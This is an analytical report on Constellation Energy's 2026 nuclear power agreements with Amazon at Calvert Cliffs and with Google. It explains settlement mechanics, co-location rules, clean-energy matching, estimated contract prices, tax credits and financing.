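Suppose the contract price is $60 per MWh, the market price at Calvert Cliffs is $45, and Amazon's share for the hour is 690 MWh. Amazon would pay Constellation the $15 per MWh difference, or $10,350. If the market price were $80 instead, Constellation would pay Amazon $20 per MWh, or $13,800. Constellation ends up with $60 per MWh in both cases.

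Amazon still has to buy electricity for its own sites, at the market price where each one stands. Its total cost for each MWh, before delivery and other charges, is:

contract price + (market price at the data centre − market price at the plant)

If power cost $50 in northern Virginia and $45 at Calvert Cliffs, Amazon would pay $50 for the electricity and $15 under the contract, or $65 in all. The $5 difference between the two power prices comes from congestion and losses on the lines between the two places, and the contract would not protect Amazon from it. Buyers therefore prefer plants where prices closely track those at their own sites. Calvert Cliffs is about 70 miles from the data centres of northern Virginia, but congestion can make prices differ even over that distance.

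In another common arrangement, the seller transfers the energy to the buyer's account with PJM, where it offsets the power the buyer's sites use. The effect on the buyer's costs is similar.

The second agreement covers retail supply, which a site also needs. A retail supplier buys enough energy and capacity to cover what the customer uses and bills the customer for it, while the local utility delivers the power and charges for the wires. The quantity usually depends on the customer's metered use. If Amazon's sites used 800 MWh in an hour when the plant contract provided 690 MWh, the supplier would buy the other 110 on the market. If they used 600, it would sell the surplus 90.

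Constellation already supplies the federal government in a similar way. Its retail subsidiaries provide more than 1 million MWh a year to over 13 agencies under a ten-year contract that began in 2025, and part of the power comes from uprates, according to Constellation.

The retail agreement may cover Amazon's sites in only some states, because state law determines whether customers can choose their supplier. Maryland, Pennsylvania, Ohio and several other PJM states let large customers choose. Virginia, where Amazon has its largest cluster of data centres, generally requires customers to buy from the local utility, with exceptions for some very large ones. Amazon could still use the plant contract to steady its costs at sites the retail agreement does not cover, because settlement payments do not depend on who supplies a site's power.

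A tracking system run by a PJM affiliate issues an electronic certificate for each MWh a plant generates, recording where and how the plant produced it. The owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. Whoever retires the certificate, which permanently removes it from the market, can claim the clean-energy attributes of that MWh. With certificates from Calvert Cliffs, Amazon could claim nuclear power for a data centre in Ohio, even if a nearby gas plant supplied more of the data centre's electricity.

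The companies have confirmed almost none of these details for Amazon's two agreements, so the steps above describe general practice.

### The data centres Amazon planned beside the plant

Amazon had also planned to build data centres on Constellation's land around Calvert Cliffs. A concept plan for the site dates from November 2024, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet that obtained documents through a public records request. The documents showed seven buildings on three campuses, each within a mile of the plant. The project would have needed 500 MW.

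The project grew before Amazon formally applied to Calvert County in May 2026. The earlier documents described seven buildings totalling less than 1.6 million square feet. The application proposed eight buildings with about 2.46 million square feet of data centre space (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). Some later news reports still listed seven buildings.

Placing a data centre beside a power plant is called co-location. Some co-located data centres connect directly to the plant, but Amazon intended to connect this one to the PJM grid. It would have signed a power purchase agreement with Constellation and become a customer of the local electric cooperative. It would also have needed a new switching station and a connection to the high-voltage lines of Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE).

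The site had other attractions. Amazon's representatives mentioned its three high-voltage transmission lines and said the data centres would take cooling water from the nuclear plant. Constellation's Joe Dominguez had earlier promoted Maryland to data centre companies because it is close to northern Virginia's fibre-optic network.

Residents found out about the project in late February 2026, when they noticed Amazon advertising for a construction manager in Lusby, a small town where it had no facilities. They then learned that county officials had known about it and kept quiet. Amazon presented its ideas at an open house on 26 March and stressed that it had not yet submitted a formal proposal, according to The BayNet's *Amazon community open house about data centers in Calvert County*. A few days later, Dominguez declined to say much about the project on a call with investors. He told them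 that data centre development was facing more scrutiny, according to a transcript in Intrinsic Alpha's *Constellation Energy Corporation*.

Opponents worried about the Chesapeake Bay, the Patuxent River and the county's forests. In emails, state officials put the clearing at more than 150 acres of trees. The Maryland Historical Trust, a state preservation agency, warned that the first campus would cut off two old tobacco barns and destroy most of one section of a historic railway. Supporters pointed to new tax revenue.

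A petition for a moratorium on data centres collected more than 10,000 signatures in a county of roughly 93,000 people. In the Republican primary on 23 June, three county commissioners who had opposed a moratorium lost to challengers critical of data centres.

On 4 August, the county announced that Amazon had withdrawn its application and "decided not to pursue" the project (977 The Bay, 2026). The county had no moratorium until 28 August, when it stopped accepting data centre applications for six months, The Banner reported.

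Amazon called the withdrawal a "business decision". Its spokesperson, Abebe Kebede, told The Banner that the company considers development timelines, customers' needs and operational requirements in such decisions. Amazon also cited its ability to deliver quickly for customers, according to *AWS Withdraws From Planned Data Center Campus Near Maryland Nuclear Plant* (Oladimeji, 2026).

Amazon said politics had not influenced its decision, according to WCBM's *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back* (2026). But political opposition is hard to separate from timelines, because by August Amazon faced a probable moratorium and a commission that would soon include several opponents of data centres, either of which could have delayed construction. Kebede also said Amazon goes ahead only where conditions support "community priorities", among other things. The opposition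 probably made the site less attractive, though Amazon has not said so.

Constellation is still interested in data centres in the county. After the withdrawal, it said that "the opportunity continues" (Condon, 2026, *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Calvert Cliffs*).

Amazon signed its power contract eight weeks later. The contract includes 500 MW of existing output, the same amount the campus would have needed, but the match does not show that Amazon redirected the campus's power. World Nuclear News does not mention the campus in its account of the deal. Because the power goes through the grid, Amazon could buy it without a data centre in Calvert County.

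### Susquehanna's change from direct supply to the grid

Amazon originally chose to take power directly from Talen's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024, Talen sold Amazon a neighbouring data centre campus, planned for up to 960 MW, with its own connection to the plant. The existing grid agreement allowed the campus to take 300 MW directly. PJM asked FERC, the federal regulator, to approve an increase to 480 MW, with a possible later increase to 960 MW.

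American Electric Power and Exelon, which own several utilities in PJM, opposed the change. They argued that large customers with direct supply could avoid costs that other grid users pay. FERC rejected the change two to one in November 2024, finding that PJM had not justified departing from its standard rules.

Talen and Amazon then rewrote the contract. Under the version announced in June 2025, the plant sends its power to the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, delivers the electricity. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* reported that Talen planned to make the physical switch during a refuelling shutdown in spring 2026 and would supply the campus directly until then.

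| | Susquehanna before the change | Susquehanna under the 2025 contract | Calvert Cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Direct connection | PJM grid | PJM grid |
| Amount | 300 MW, with a proposed rise to 480 MW | Up to 1,920 MW | 690 MW |
| Amazon sites | One campus beside the plant | Any in Pennsylvania | Operations in PJM, not named |
| Delivery | Plant's own connection | PPL Electric Utilities | Local utilities |

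Because the power arrives over the grid, Amazon can divide it among several Pennsylvania campuses and build them at the same time, without waiting for one site to be ready. Amazon also gave up an option to limit its purchase to 480 MW. Deliveries are due to reach between 840 and 1,200 MW by 2029, depending on how fast Amazon builds.

Under the Susquehanna contract, if a reactor stops, Talen can replace the missing electricity with power from its other plants, but any power it supplies as carbon-free has to come from Susquehanna. The Calvert Cliffs contract could work the same way, since Constellation owns many other plants.

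The two deals differ most clearly in geographical scope. Talen can supply Amazon's sites across Pennsylvania, while Constellation's retail agreement refers to Amazon's operations in PJM, so it could cover several states.

### The federal rules on co-location

The argument over direct supply is about where the meter is. A data centre wired to a plant can sit "behind the meter" that measures what the plant sends to the grid. The grid operator then records less output from the plant rather than a new customer. PJM's transmission charges depend mainly on how much power customers draw from the grid at peak times, so the data centre might pay little for the network, though it may still depend on the grid if the reactor stops.

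Constellation filed a complaint against PJM, seeking clearer rules. In February 2025, FERC combined that complaint with a wider review. PJM replied that its existing rules were adequate but accepted that some might need clarifying. PJM's independent market monitor warned that other customers could end up subsidising co-located data centres. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, disagreed, calling co-location "a commercial arrangement—not a system problem."

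In December 2025, FERC decided that PJM's rules were inadequate. It allowed co-location to continue and ordered PJM to offer customers new kinds of transmission service alongside the ordinary one:

- With firm contract demand service, the customer reserves a set amount of power from the grid and agrees not to draw more.
- With non-firm contract demand service, the customer also agrees to a limit, but PJM can interrupt the supply when the grid is under strain.
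- Interim non-firm service gives the customer an interruptible supply until the upgrades needed for full service are ready.

A data centre that gets most of its electricity from the plant next door can pay for a smaller amount of grid service. In exchange, it must stay within that amount even if the plant stops generating. FERC left PJM to propose the detailed terms.

The contract for Calvert Cliffs should avoid most of this argument because no data centre will sit behind the plant's meter, and Amazon's sites can take ordinary service from their local utilities. Unlike Talen, Constellation does not need special permission to divert existing output away from the grid. It does need the right to send another 190 MW into the network, which PJM grants after studying whether the lines can carry the extra power.

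Constellation's executives had already said in November 2025 that they were concentrating on contracts for power delivered over the grid, according to the Chinese-language summary in Statement Dog's *Constellation Energy Corp (CEG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

Amazon has to pay for its sites' use of the transmission network whether or not it has a contract with a nuclear plant, and a large new data centre may need its own substation or line. For the abandoned Calvert County campus, Amazon said it would pay for its electricity and for upgrades to the transmission lines. BGE would have required a long-term financial commitment so that other customers would not have to pay to connect and serve the project. Nobody has published comparable terms for the sites that the new contract will support.

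### Matching Amazon's use with clean power

Nobody can trace electricity from a plant to a user, so companies support their claims about clean power by matching the electricity they use with certificates for what a plant has generated. The result depends heavily on the period they match over.

Under annual matching, a company adds up its electricity use for the year and buys certificates for the same number of MWh. A data centre that uses a constant 100 MW needs 876,000 MWh a year. A 500 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 20% generates that much, so the data centre could claim to be 100% solar-powered even though it would rely on other plants at night.

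Hourly matching counts clean power only up to the amount the company uses in the same hour. If the data centre uses 100 MWh between noon and one o'clock and the solar farm generates 400 MWh, only 100 MWh counts, and the surplus cannot be counted toward the evening's use. Since the sun is up for only about half the hours in a year, the solar farm could match at most about half of the data centre's use.

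A nuclear plant does much better by this measure. Suppose Amazon had data centres using a constant 690 MW and received equal shares from the two uprated reactors. If one reactor stopped to refuel for 27 days, as Unit 1 did in 2026, Amazon would receive 345 MW during that time. With no other shutdowns, Calvert Cliffs would match about 96% of those data centres' annual use, whether Amazon counted by the hour or by the year. If the contract let Amazon take its full 690 MW from whichever reactor was running, the figure would be 100%.

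Constellation already sells hourly matching. The company says it agreed in 2023 to provide nuclear attributes covering up to 35% of the electricity used by a Microsoft data centre, to fill gaps left by wind and solar power. In 2025, the manufacturer Gore added hourly matching to an earlier purchase of about 110,000 MWh of clean energy a year. It is not clear whether Amazon's agreements include the service.

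Amazon has previously relied on annual totals, as when it reported matching all its 2023 electricity use with renewable energy. Hourly matching may soon matter more because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the emissions accounting rules most large companies use, proposed in late 2025 that companies be required to match clean power by the hour and within the same grid region. Power from Calvert Cliffs would be well suited to meeting such a rule for Amazon's sites in PJM.

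If Amazon receives and retires the certificates, it could fairly claim to match about 5.7 million MWh of its annual use in PJM with nuclear power, assuming a 95% capacity factor. To claim an hourly match, it would also need records showing when the plant ran and when its own sites used electricity. It could not accurately say that Calvert Cliffs physically powers a particular data centre.

Amazon could claim to have added clean power only for the output from the uprates. If it bought the certificates for the plant's existing output, other customers could no longer claim that output, but the transfer alone would not reduce emissions.

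## What Amazon may be paying and what Constellation gains

Amazon and Constellation have not disclosed the contract price, so every figure for it is an estimate. Constellation's gain is the difference between that price and what the same power would have earned in PJM's markets.

### Revenue without the contract

Without Amazon, Constellation would sell the plant's energy in the energy market and its capacity in the capacity auctions. Suppose energy at Calvert Cliffs averages $45 per MWh over a year. At a 95% capacity factor, each megawatt would produce 8,322 MWh and earn about $374,000. At the price from PJM's July auction, it would also earn nearly $119,000 for capacity, or about $14 per MWh. The total is about $59 per MWh.

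On those assumptions, the 500 MW of existing output that Amazon is buying would bring in about $247 million a year. Without a long-term buyer, Constellation might not build the other 190 MW.

Market revenue can change quickly. The 500 MW would earn about $59 million a year in capacity revenue at the latest auction price, compared with only $5 million at the 2024/25 price and about $101 million at the price PJM estimates the latest auction would have reached without the temporary ceiling. A change of $10 per MWh in energy prices would raise or lower revenue by another $42 million a year. PJM's auctions have set capacity prices only up to May 2029, and deliveries to Amazon may not have started by then.

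### The nuclear production tax credit

A federal tax credit protects Constellation from part of any fall in prices. Congress created it in 2022 for reactors that were already operating, and it shrinks as a plant's revenue rises. govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* gives the formula in cents per kilowatt-hour. In dollars per MWh, it is:

credit = 5 × [base amount − 16% × (receipts − threshold)]

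"Receipts" are the plant's average revenue per MWh, including payments for services sold with the electricity, such as capacity. If receipts are below the threshold, the owner gets the full credit. This is five times the base amount, but only if the owner pays prevailing local wages for repairs and alterations. The credit cannot fall below zero.

For 2024, the base amount was $3 and the threshold was $25. The law adjusts both for inflation and rounds them. Holland & Knight's *IRS Releases 2025 Inflation Adjustments for Sections 45U, 45V and 45Z* (2025) gives the rounded amounts for 2025 as $3 and $26. The IRS (2026) has since published an inflation factor for 2026, but the rounded amounts are probably the same as in 2025. The threshold would reach $27 only if prices across the economy had risen by about 3.5% in 2025, and they rose by less.

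With these figures, the maximum credit is $15 per MWh, and it falls by 80 cents for every dollar of receipts above $26. The table shows a year of low prices and a year at the $59 calculated above.

| Per MWh | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts from energy and capacity | $30.00 | $59.00 |
| Receipts above the $26 threshold | $4.00 | $33.00 |
| Reduction in the credit (80%) | $3.20 | $26.40 |
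| Credit | $11.80 | $0 |
| Receipts plus credit | $41.80 | $59.00 |

In the low-price year, the credit would be worth about $176 million across the plant's existing output. In the high-price year, the reduction would exceed the maximum credit, so Constellation would get no credit.

The credit runs out when receipts reach $44.75. The 2024 limit was $43.75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Tax Credits*. The credit only partly protects the owner from falling receipts, though investors often call it a price floor. As receipts fall from $44.75 to $26, the owner's total income, including the credit, falls from $44.75 to $41. Below $26, the credit stops growing, and the owner bears any further fall in full.

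The credit is also temporary, covering only electricity sold in tax years that begin before 1 January 2033, according to the IRS's *Zero-Emission Nuclear Power Production Credit*. If Amazon's deliveries began in January 2029, the credit would be available for only the first four of the contract's 20 years. Unless Congress extends it, Constellation will have no such protection on power it sells at market prices after 2032, so much of the contract's value to Constellation may lie in its later years.

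Before then, the contract could slightly weaken the credit's protection for the rest of the plant, because the formula uses a facility's total receipts. Suppose market revenue fell to $30 per MWh while Amazon paid $80 for 690 of the plant's 1,980 MW. Average receipts would be about $47, and Constellation would lose the credit of $11.80 per MWh on everything it sold. This assumes that the IRS would treat the two reactors as one facility and count Amazon's payments as receipts.

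The 190 MW from the uprates may qualify for a separate federal credit for new clean generation. The credit can cover about 30% of eligible construction costs, which would reduce the price Constellation needs from Amazon.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated the contract's value relative to the tax-credit floor. It used Constellation's guide for investors, which says that selling 1,000 MW at $20 to $50 per MWh above the floor adds $125 million to $325 million a year to free cash flow before growth spending. This is the money left after a company has paid its running costs, taxes and investment bills other than those for expansion projects such as uprates.

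At a 95% capacity factor, 1,000 MW produces about 8.3 million MWh a year. An extra $20 per MWh would bring in $166 million a year, and an extra $50 would bring in $416 million. Constellation's figures are roughly a quarter lower, which is about what income taxes would take. Scaled to Amazon's 690 MW, Constellation's figures come to about $86 million to $224 million a year.

These figures show how Constellation's cash flow would change with the price. They do not estimate the price, because the $20 and $50 are assumptions that Constellation applies to any contract of this kind. If the floor is the $44.75 at which the credit runs out, the range covers contract prices from about $65 to $95 per MWh. Goldman's calculation gives no reason to think either end is more likely.

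The range also overstates what Constellation gains if market prices stay high. If market revenue is $59 per MWh, a contract price of $65 would add only about $6, even though it is $20 above the floor. Even without Amazon, Constellation would earn most of the $86 million at the bottom of the range.

The guide fits the new output less well. The 190 MW would earn nothing without the uprates, so all of its revenue is a gain, but Constellation has to pay for the uprates first. At $80 per MWh, the new output would bring in about $126 million a year before running costs and tax. Judging by other uprates, the work could cost roughly $570 million to $920 million, or five to seven years of that revenue.

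### What other contracts suggest about the price

Two agreements from June 2025 are more useful for estimating Amazon's price. One is Meta's contract for the Clinton plant. Constellation did not disclose the price of that contract, but Jefferies estimated it at around $70 per MWh, according to Utility Dive. Jefferies put that about $20 above what energy and capacity together would earn in Illinois from 2028.

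Amazon is probably paying more than that. Clinton is in a different wholesale market, run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and its contract supports only 30 MW of new output. Jefferies and the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners thought the price was relatively low partly because the uprate was small and partly because Meta does not take physical delivery of the power. Amazon's contract supports more than six times as much new output and comes with a retail supply agreement.

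Jefferies said Constellation had also given investors a range of $80 to $88 per MWh in early 2025 for future contracts delivered over the grid. The Calvert Cliffs contract is of that type. However, the range was Constellation's own view of what it could charge, before it had signed either the Google or the Amazon agreement.

The other agreement is Amazon's contract with Talen for power from Susquehanna, which Power Magazine reported as worth $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon received the full 1,920 MW for all 17 years, the price would be about $66 per MWh. That estimate is too low because deliveries do not reach the full amount until about 2032. If deliveries rose steadily from 300 MW in 2026 to about 1,000 MW in 2029 and 1,920 MW in 2032, Amazon would buy roughly 220 million MWh at an average of about $81 per MWh.

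Talen also expects up to $1.4 billion a year once deliveries reach 1,920 MW. That works out to $83 per MWh if Talen supplies the full amount every hour, or $88 if it averages 95% of that. Both figures include price increases of 2% a year from 2028, so the starting price is lower.

Susquehanna is the closer comparison because it has the same buyer and is also in PJM, but the $18 billion is not a guaranteed payment. Amazon has promised to buy minimum amounts that rise over time. If it falls short, it pays Talen the difference between the contract and market prices, up to a cap. The price also covers backup from Talen's other plants, and the contract does not depend on an uprate, though the companies agreed to study one. Location also affects the comparison, since wholesale power usually costs more around Baltimore than in eastern Pennsylvania.

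| Contract or guidance | Estimated price per MWh | Main difference from Calvert Cliffs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton | About $70 | Different market, small uprate |
| Constellation's early 2025 range | $80–$88 | Seller's guidance, no specific plant |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | $81–$88 | No uprate, includes retail supply and backup |
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island Unit 1 | $98–$115 | Restart of a closed reactor |

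Morgan Stanley gave the lower Microsoft figure and Jefferies gave the higher one. They are a poor guide to the Amazon price because most of Amazon's power comes from equipment that is already running.

The comparisons suggest that Amazon is paying about $80 to $90 per MWh. At that price, it would pay Constellation about $460 million to $520 million a year for 690 MW, or $9 billion to $10 billion over 20 years if the price did not rise. The true price could easily fall outside this range. The tight capacity auctions since June 2025 have probably strengthened Constellation's position, though doubts about how many data centres developers will build may have helped Amazon.

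A price in that range would put Constellation's gain near the middle of Goldman's figures. If inflation runs at 2.5% a year, the power price at which the tax credit runs out would rise to about $51 by 2030. A contract price of $80 to $90 would be roughly $30 to $40 above that, which works out to about $130 million to $180 million of cash flow a year under Constellation's guide.

### How a fixed price supports borrowing

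Lenders want to know whether a borrower could still make its payments in a bad year, so they will lend more against income from a fixed price than against income that moves with the market.

Suppose Calvert Cliffs costs $30 per MWh to run, and a lender fears that market revenue could fall to $40 per MWh. On the 5.74 million MWh that Amazon would buy each year, the plant would then have $57 million left to repay debt. Lenders usually want a margin for error. If this one required $1.40 of income for every dollar of debt payments, Constellation could afford payments of $41 million a year, which would support a loan of about $470 million at 6% interest over 20 years.

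If Amazon paid a fixed $80 instead, the plant would have $287 million left each year, and the same lender could lend about $2.35 billion. These figures are invented, and Constellation may borrow as a company rather than against one plant. The contract would still help, because lenders and credit-rating agencies look at how much of a company's income is secure. Amazon is also a very safe customer because its income far exceeds these bills.

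The contract does not remove other risks, including long reactor shutdowns and cost overruns on the uprates. Inflation is also a risk if the contract price does not rise each year. With inflation of 2.5% a year, $80 after 20 years would buy only what $49 buys at the start. Annual increases of 2%, like those in the Susquehanna contract, would offset most of that loss.

### The federal loan offer

On 27 October 2026, the Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment to lend Constellation up to $5 billion for uprates and modernisation. The loan would cover Calvert Cliffs, Limerick in Pennsylvania and six plants in Illinois, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026). Together, the projects would add nearly 1,100 MW.

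The department has not yet lent any money. Constellation must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, and the two sides must then agree on the final documents. The commitment is not in itself a final decision by Constellation to go ahead with any particular uprate, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

The offer comes from a programme that the department launched in March 2026 to add 5,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2029 through uprates, restarts and longer operating lives. The new output at Calvert Cliffs would arrive after that date. Under the programme, the department can finance up to 80% of an uprate's eligible costs.

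Neither the department nor Constellation has published a figure for each plant. Constellation says the Google and Amazon agreements have led it to invest more than $7 billion to add about 1,080 MW. Calvert Cliffs would receive about $880 million if the full $5 billion were divided in proportion to new output, or about $2 billion if it were divided in proportion to planned investment, which exceeds $3 billion at the plant. The plant's actual share will depend partly on how much of that investment the department accepts as eligible.

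The loan's main benefit would be a lower interest rate. For each percentage point below private lenders' rates, Constellation would save up to $50 million in the first year after borrowing the full amount, and less as it repaid the debt. The Amazon contract should make the loan easier to obtain because it gives the government a clearer idea of how Constellation would repay it.

### The market's response and the third-quarter results

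By late November 2026, Constellation's shares had lost any gain from the Amazon and Google agreements. They closed at $235.28 on 25 November, eight weeks after the Amazon announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Constellation Energy Falls to $235.28, Undercutting Its Prior Annual Low* (2026). This was their lowest close in a year, below the previous low on 1 July.

This does not show that investors disliked the contract, which is small compared with the company. Constellation has about 360 million shares, so Goldman's range equals 24 to 62 cents per share a year, and most of that money is years away. By comparison, Constellation (2025) expected adjusted operating earnings of $9.05 to $9.45 per share for 2025.

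Power prices matter much more to Constellation's value. Its reactors produce roughly 180 million MWh a year, so a $1 per MWh change across all of that output would be worth about $180 million before tax. A small fall in the power prices investors expect could cancel out the entire gain from the Amazon contract. Such a fall is plausible given doubts about PJM's demand forecasts, although the shares may have dropped for other reasons.

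On 9 November, Constellation reported third-quarter earnings well above expectations and raised its targets for the year, according to BFM Bourse's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions*. The Amazon contract did not contribute to those earnings, because Constellation announced it on the last day of the quarter.

After the results, Constellation described a new kind of contract for large customers. Martucci (2026) reported in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* that the contract would combine power from existing reactors with new capacity from batteries, other generation and demand response (paying customers to use less when supply is tight).

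Constellation may need such an alternative because it has already committed most of its planned uprates. In June 2025, it expected them to add as much as 1,000 MW by the end of the decade, and the Google and Amazon agreements together account for 1,080 MW. It could still find more uprates at other plants, and the federal loan offer includes an option to finance them. Otherwise, the next customer that wants new capacity along with existing nuclear power may have to accept batteries or gas.

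## How the deal compares with Google's

Six days after the Amazon announcement, Constellation announced two power agreements with Google. The first is a 20-year power purchase agreement that supports 890 MW of uprates. The second runs for 15 years and covers 2,700 MW from plants already operating in PJM. Constellation's headline gave only the 890 MW, so the larger agreement is easy to miss.

### Google's two agreements

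The uprates would raise the output of 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion in them and expects to finish the first by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Google's head of energy and power, Corio (2026), wrote that the full 890 MW would reach the grid before the end of 2032. Constellation likens this to adding a large new reactor. The newest American reactors, at Vogtle, produce about 1,100 MW each, so the uprates would add about 80% as much capacity as one of them.

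Knapp (2026) reported in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal* that one of the six plants is Salem in New Jersey. Constellation owns about 43% of Salem. The New Jersey energy company PSEG owns the rest and runs the plant, so Constellation cannot carry out the uprate there alone. It is unclear whether the 890 MW includes all of Salem's extra output or only Constellation's share. World Nuclear News does not name the other five plants or divide the 890 MW among them.

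Google calls this an agreement "to fund nuclear reactor uprates", while World Nuclear News attributes the $4.3 billion investment to Constellation. Both can be right if Constellation makes the investment and Google pays for it gradually through the price of its power, as Amazon probably will at Calvert Cliffs. Corio calls Google the "anchor customer" for the projects, meaning that its long-term payments make the investment safe enough for Constellation to go ahead.

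World Nuclear News describes the second contract as an "energy supply agreement" for an additional 2,700 MW. Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026), which cites Constellation's press release, gives Google's total as nearly 3,600 MW, consistent with 890 plus 2,700. Constellation also owns gas plants, but Enerdata attributes all of this power to nuclear ones. Constellation says the agreement will keep existing plants economically viable "without taking resources off the grid", so they should keep supplying PJM's network, as Calvert Cliffs will.

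The financial form of the 2,700 MW agreement is less clear. Its name suggests that Constellation will supply Google's sites, much as a retail supplier would. The quantity could then follow Google's metered use, and 2,700 MW might be a ceiling that Google reaches only after it builds more data centres. Alternatively, the two companies could settle the difference between an agreed price and the market price in cash. If that settlement covered the full 2,700 MW at a 95% capacity factor, one company would pay the other about $225 million a year for a difference of $10 per MWh.

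The agreement may or may not include capacity. At the price in July's auction, 2,700 MW of capacity is worth about $320 million a year.

Together, the two agreements could supply about 30 million MWh a year, around a sixth of what Constellation's reactors produce now. Amazon's contract alone comes to about 3% of the reactors' current output.

Google and Constellation also agreed on a framework for evaluating new clean generation, storage and demand response, starting in PJM. World Nuclear News gives no quantity, budget or date for the framework, so it is about as tentative as Constellation's hope of building new reactors at Calvert Cliffs. The hybrid contracts that Martucci reported in November use a similar mix of resources.

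### The two deals side by side

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| Length | 20 years | 20 years for the uprates, 15 years for existing output |
| New output | 190 MW | 890 MW |
| Existing output | 500 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Total | 690 MW | 3,590 MW |
| Uprate sites | One plant, two reactors | Six plants, 11 reactors |
| Announced investment | More than $3 billion | More than $4.3 billion |
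| First uprate | 2030 | By 2028 |
| Last uprate | 2032 | Before the end of 2032 |
| Related contracts | Retail supply agreement for Amazon's operations in PJM | Five-year cloud and AI contract, framework for new projects |
| Terms not reported | Price, start date, size of the retail agreement | Prices, start dates, new output at each plant, form of the 2,700 MW agreement, value of the cloud contract |

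Amazon's deal is about a fifth the size of Google's, whether measured by new output (190 MW and 890 MW) or total purchases (690 MW and 3,590 MW). Comparing Amazon's 690 MW with Google's 890 MW makes Amazon's deal look more than three-quarters the size of Google's, which is misleading because Amazon's figure includes 500 MW that Calvert Cliffs already produces, while all of Google's 890 MW is new. Walton avoids this problem by adding up only the new output, which comes to almost 1,100 MW for the two deals.

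Constellation signed roughly 920 MW of nuclear contracts in the second quarter of 2026, of which about 890 MW was existing output, according to Nuclear News. That 890 MW does not involve Google, and Walmart's agreement accounts for the other 30 MW. Amazon's contract includes 190 MW from uprates, so it was probably not among these contracts, and their start dates of 2029 to 2032 are a weak guide to when Amazon's deliveries will begin.

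### How much of each purchase is new

New output makes up 27.5% of Amazon's purchase and about 25% of Google's, measured in megawatts. Counting contract length raises Google's share, because its purchase of existing output ends after 15 years while its purchase from the uprates lasts 20. If every contract delivered its full amount throughout, new output would supply about 30.5% of the energy Google bought and still 27.5% of Amazon's. Gradual deliveries would change both figures by a few percentage points, so the gap is too small to show that either company made a greener purchase.

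Google's 20-year contract is also entirely for new output, while Amazon's is not. But this is partly a result of how the companies divided their purchases. Amazon could have signed one contract for 190 MW from the uprates and another for 500 MW of existing output. The first would have been entirely for new output, with no change to the power plants or Amazon's total purchase. A fairer comparison counts everything each company is buying.

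### The cost of each new megawatt

Google's deal works out to about $4.8 million for each new megawatt ($4.3 billion divided by 890 MW), and Amazon's to about $15.8 million ($3 billion divided by 190 MW). If both figures were uprate costs, Constellation could add three times as much output by spending the Calvert Cliffs money at its other plants.

Much of the $3 billion probably goes toward keeping Calvert Cliffs running into the 2050s, so the second figure isn't the cost of the uprate alone. If the uprate cost the same per megawatt as Google's, about $2.1 billion would be left for everything else. Spread over the plant's existing 1,790 MW, that is about $1.2 million per megawatt for another 20 years of operation, less than a tenth of what a new reactor costs.

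The actual split could be quite different. The Calvert Cliffs uprate may be harder than the average project in Google's deal, because earlier owners already used the cheapest ways to increase the plant's output.

Google's $4.8 million is also only an average. Constellation has told the NRC that it plans both measurement and extended uprates, so costs could vary widely among the 11 reactors. Some of the $4.3 billion may also pay to replace equipment that was wearing out anyway, which would make the true cost of the extra output lower.

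The average works out to $4,800 per kilowatt, above Fidlow's minimum of $3,000 for larger uprates and below the roughly $6,000 that Florida Power & Light spent at St. Lucie and Turkey Point. If Constellation's costs rose to the Florida level, Google's 890 MW would cost about $5.3 billion. Inflation since the Florida projects finished more than a decade ago could push the figure higher.

### Google's sale of cloud and AI services

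Constellation is also a Google customer. It has chosen Google Cloud and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, under what World Nuclear News calls an expanded five-year technology alliance. Amazon sells similar services through Amazon Web Services but did not announce a sale of them to Constellation alongside its power contract.

Corio writes that Constellation will use Gemini's "agentic workflows", in which an AI model carries out a series of tasks with limited supervision. The workflows are meant to help Constellation plan uprates faster, streamline construction and produce more power at its plants. Corio does not mention using Gemini to control a reactor.

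The software could plausibly save time, because planning an uprate involves a lot of engineering analysis and paperwork. It is less likely to help with late deliveries of turbines and transformers, or with the two-year wait between refuelling shutdowns at a plant such as Calvert Cliffs. World Nuclear News reports no estimate of the savings. If the five-year contract began in October 2026, it will end in late 2031, about a year before the last uprates are due.

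Even if the companies eventually disclose Google's power price, it would be an imperfect guide to what Amazon pays, because Google and Constellation buy from each other and can move value between the power and cloud contracts. Google could have agreed to pay more for power in return for a larger cloud contract, or Constellation could have accepted less in return for cheaper computing. Across both power agreements, a difference of $1 per MWh is worth about $30 million a year. Nothing in the announcements shows that the companies made such a trade.

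The prices in Google's two power agreements could affect each other. Constellation has to recover the cost of the uprates, and it could charge a high price for the 890 MW or spread part of the cost over the 2,700 MW. Amazon's contract may already do something similar by combining old and new output in one purchase.

### Timing and concentration of risk

Google should receive new output earlier than Amazon. Its first uprate is due by 2028, two years before the earliest date for Calvert Cliffs. According to Corio, Google expects its agreements for existing and dormant reactors to provide nearly a quarter of the Department of Energy's 5,000 MW goal by the end of the decade, or almost 1,250 MW. Just over 600 MW of that would come from restarting the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and about 96 MW from uprates in Georgia. That leaves roughly 500 to 550 MW for Constellation to deliver by about 2030,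 and the other 340 to 390 MW would come later.

By the end of 2030, Constellation will probably finish no more than the uprate of Calvert Cliffs Unit 1, which would add about 95 MW.

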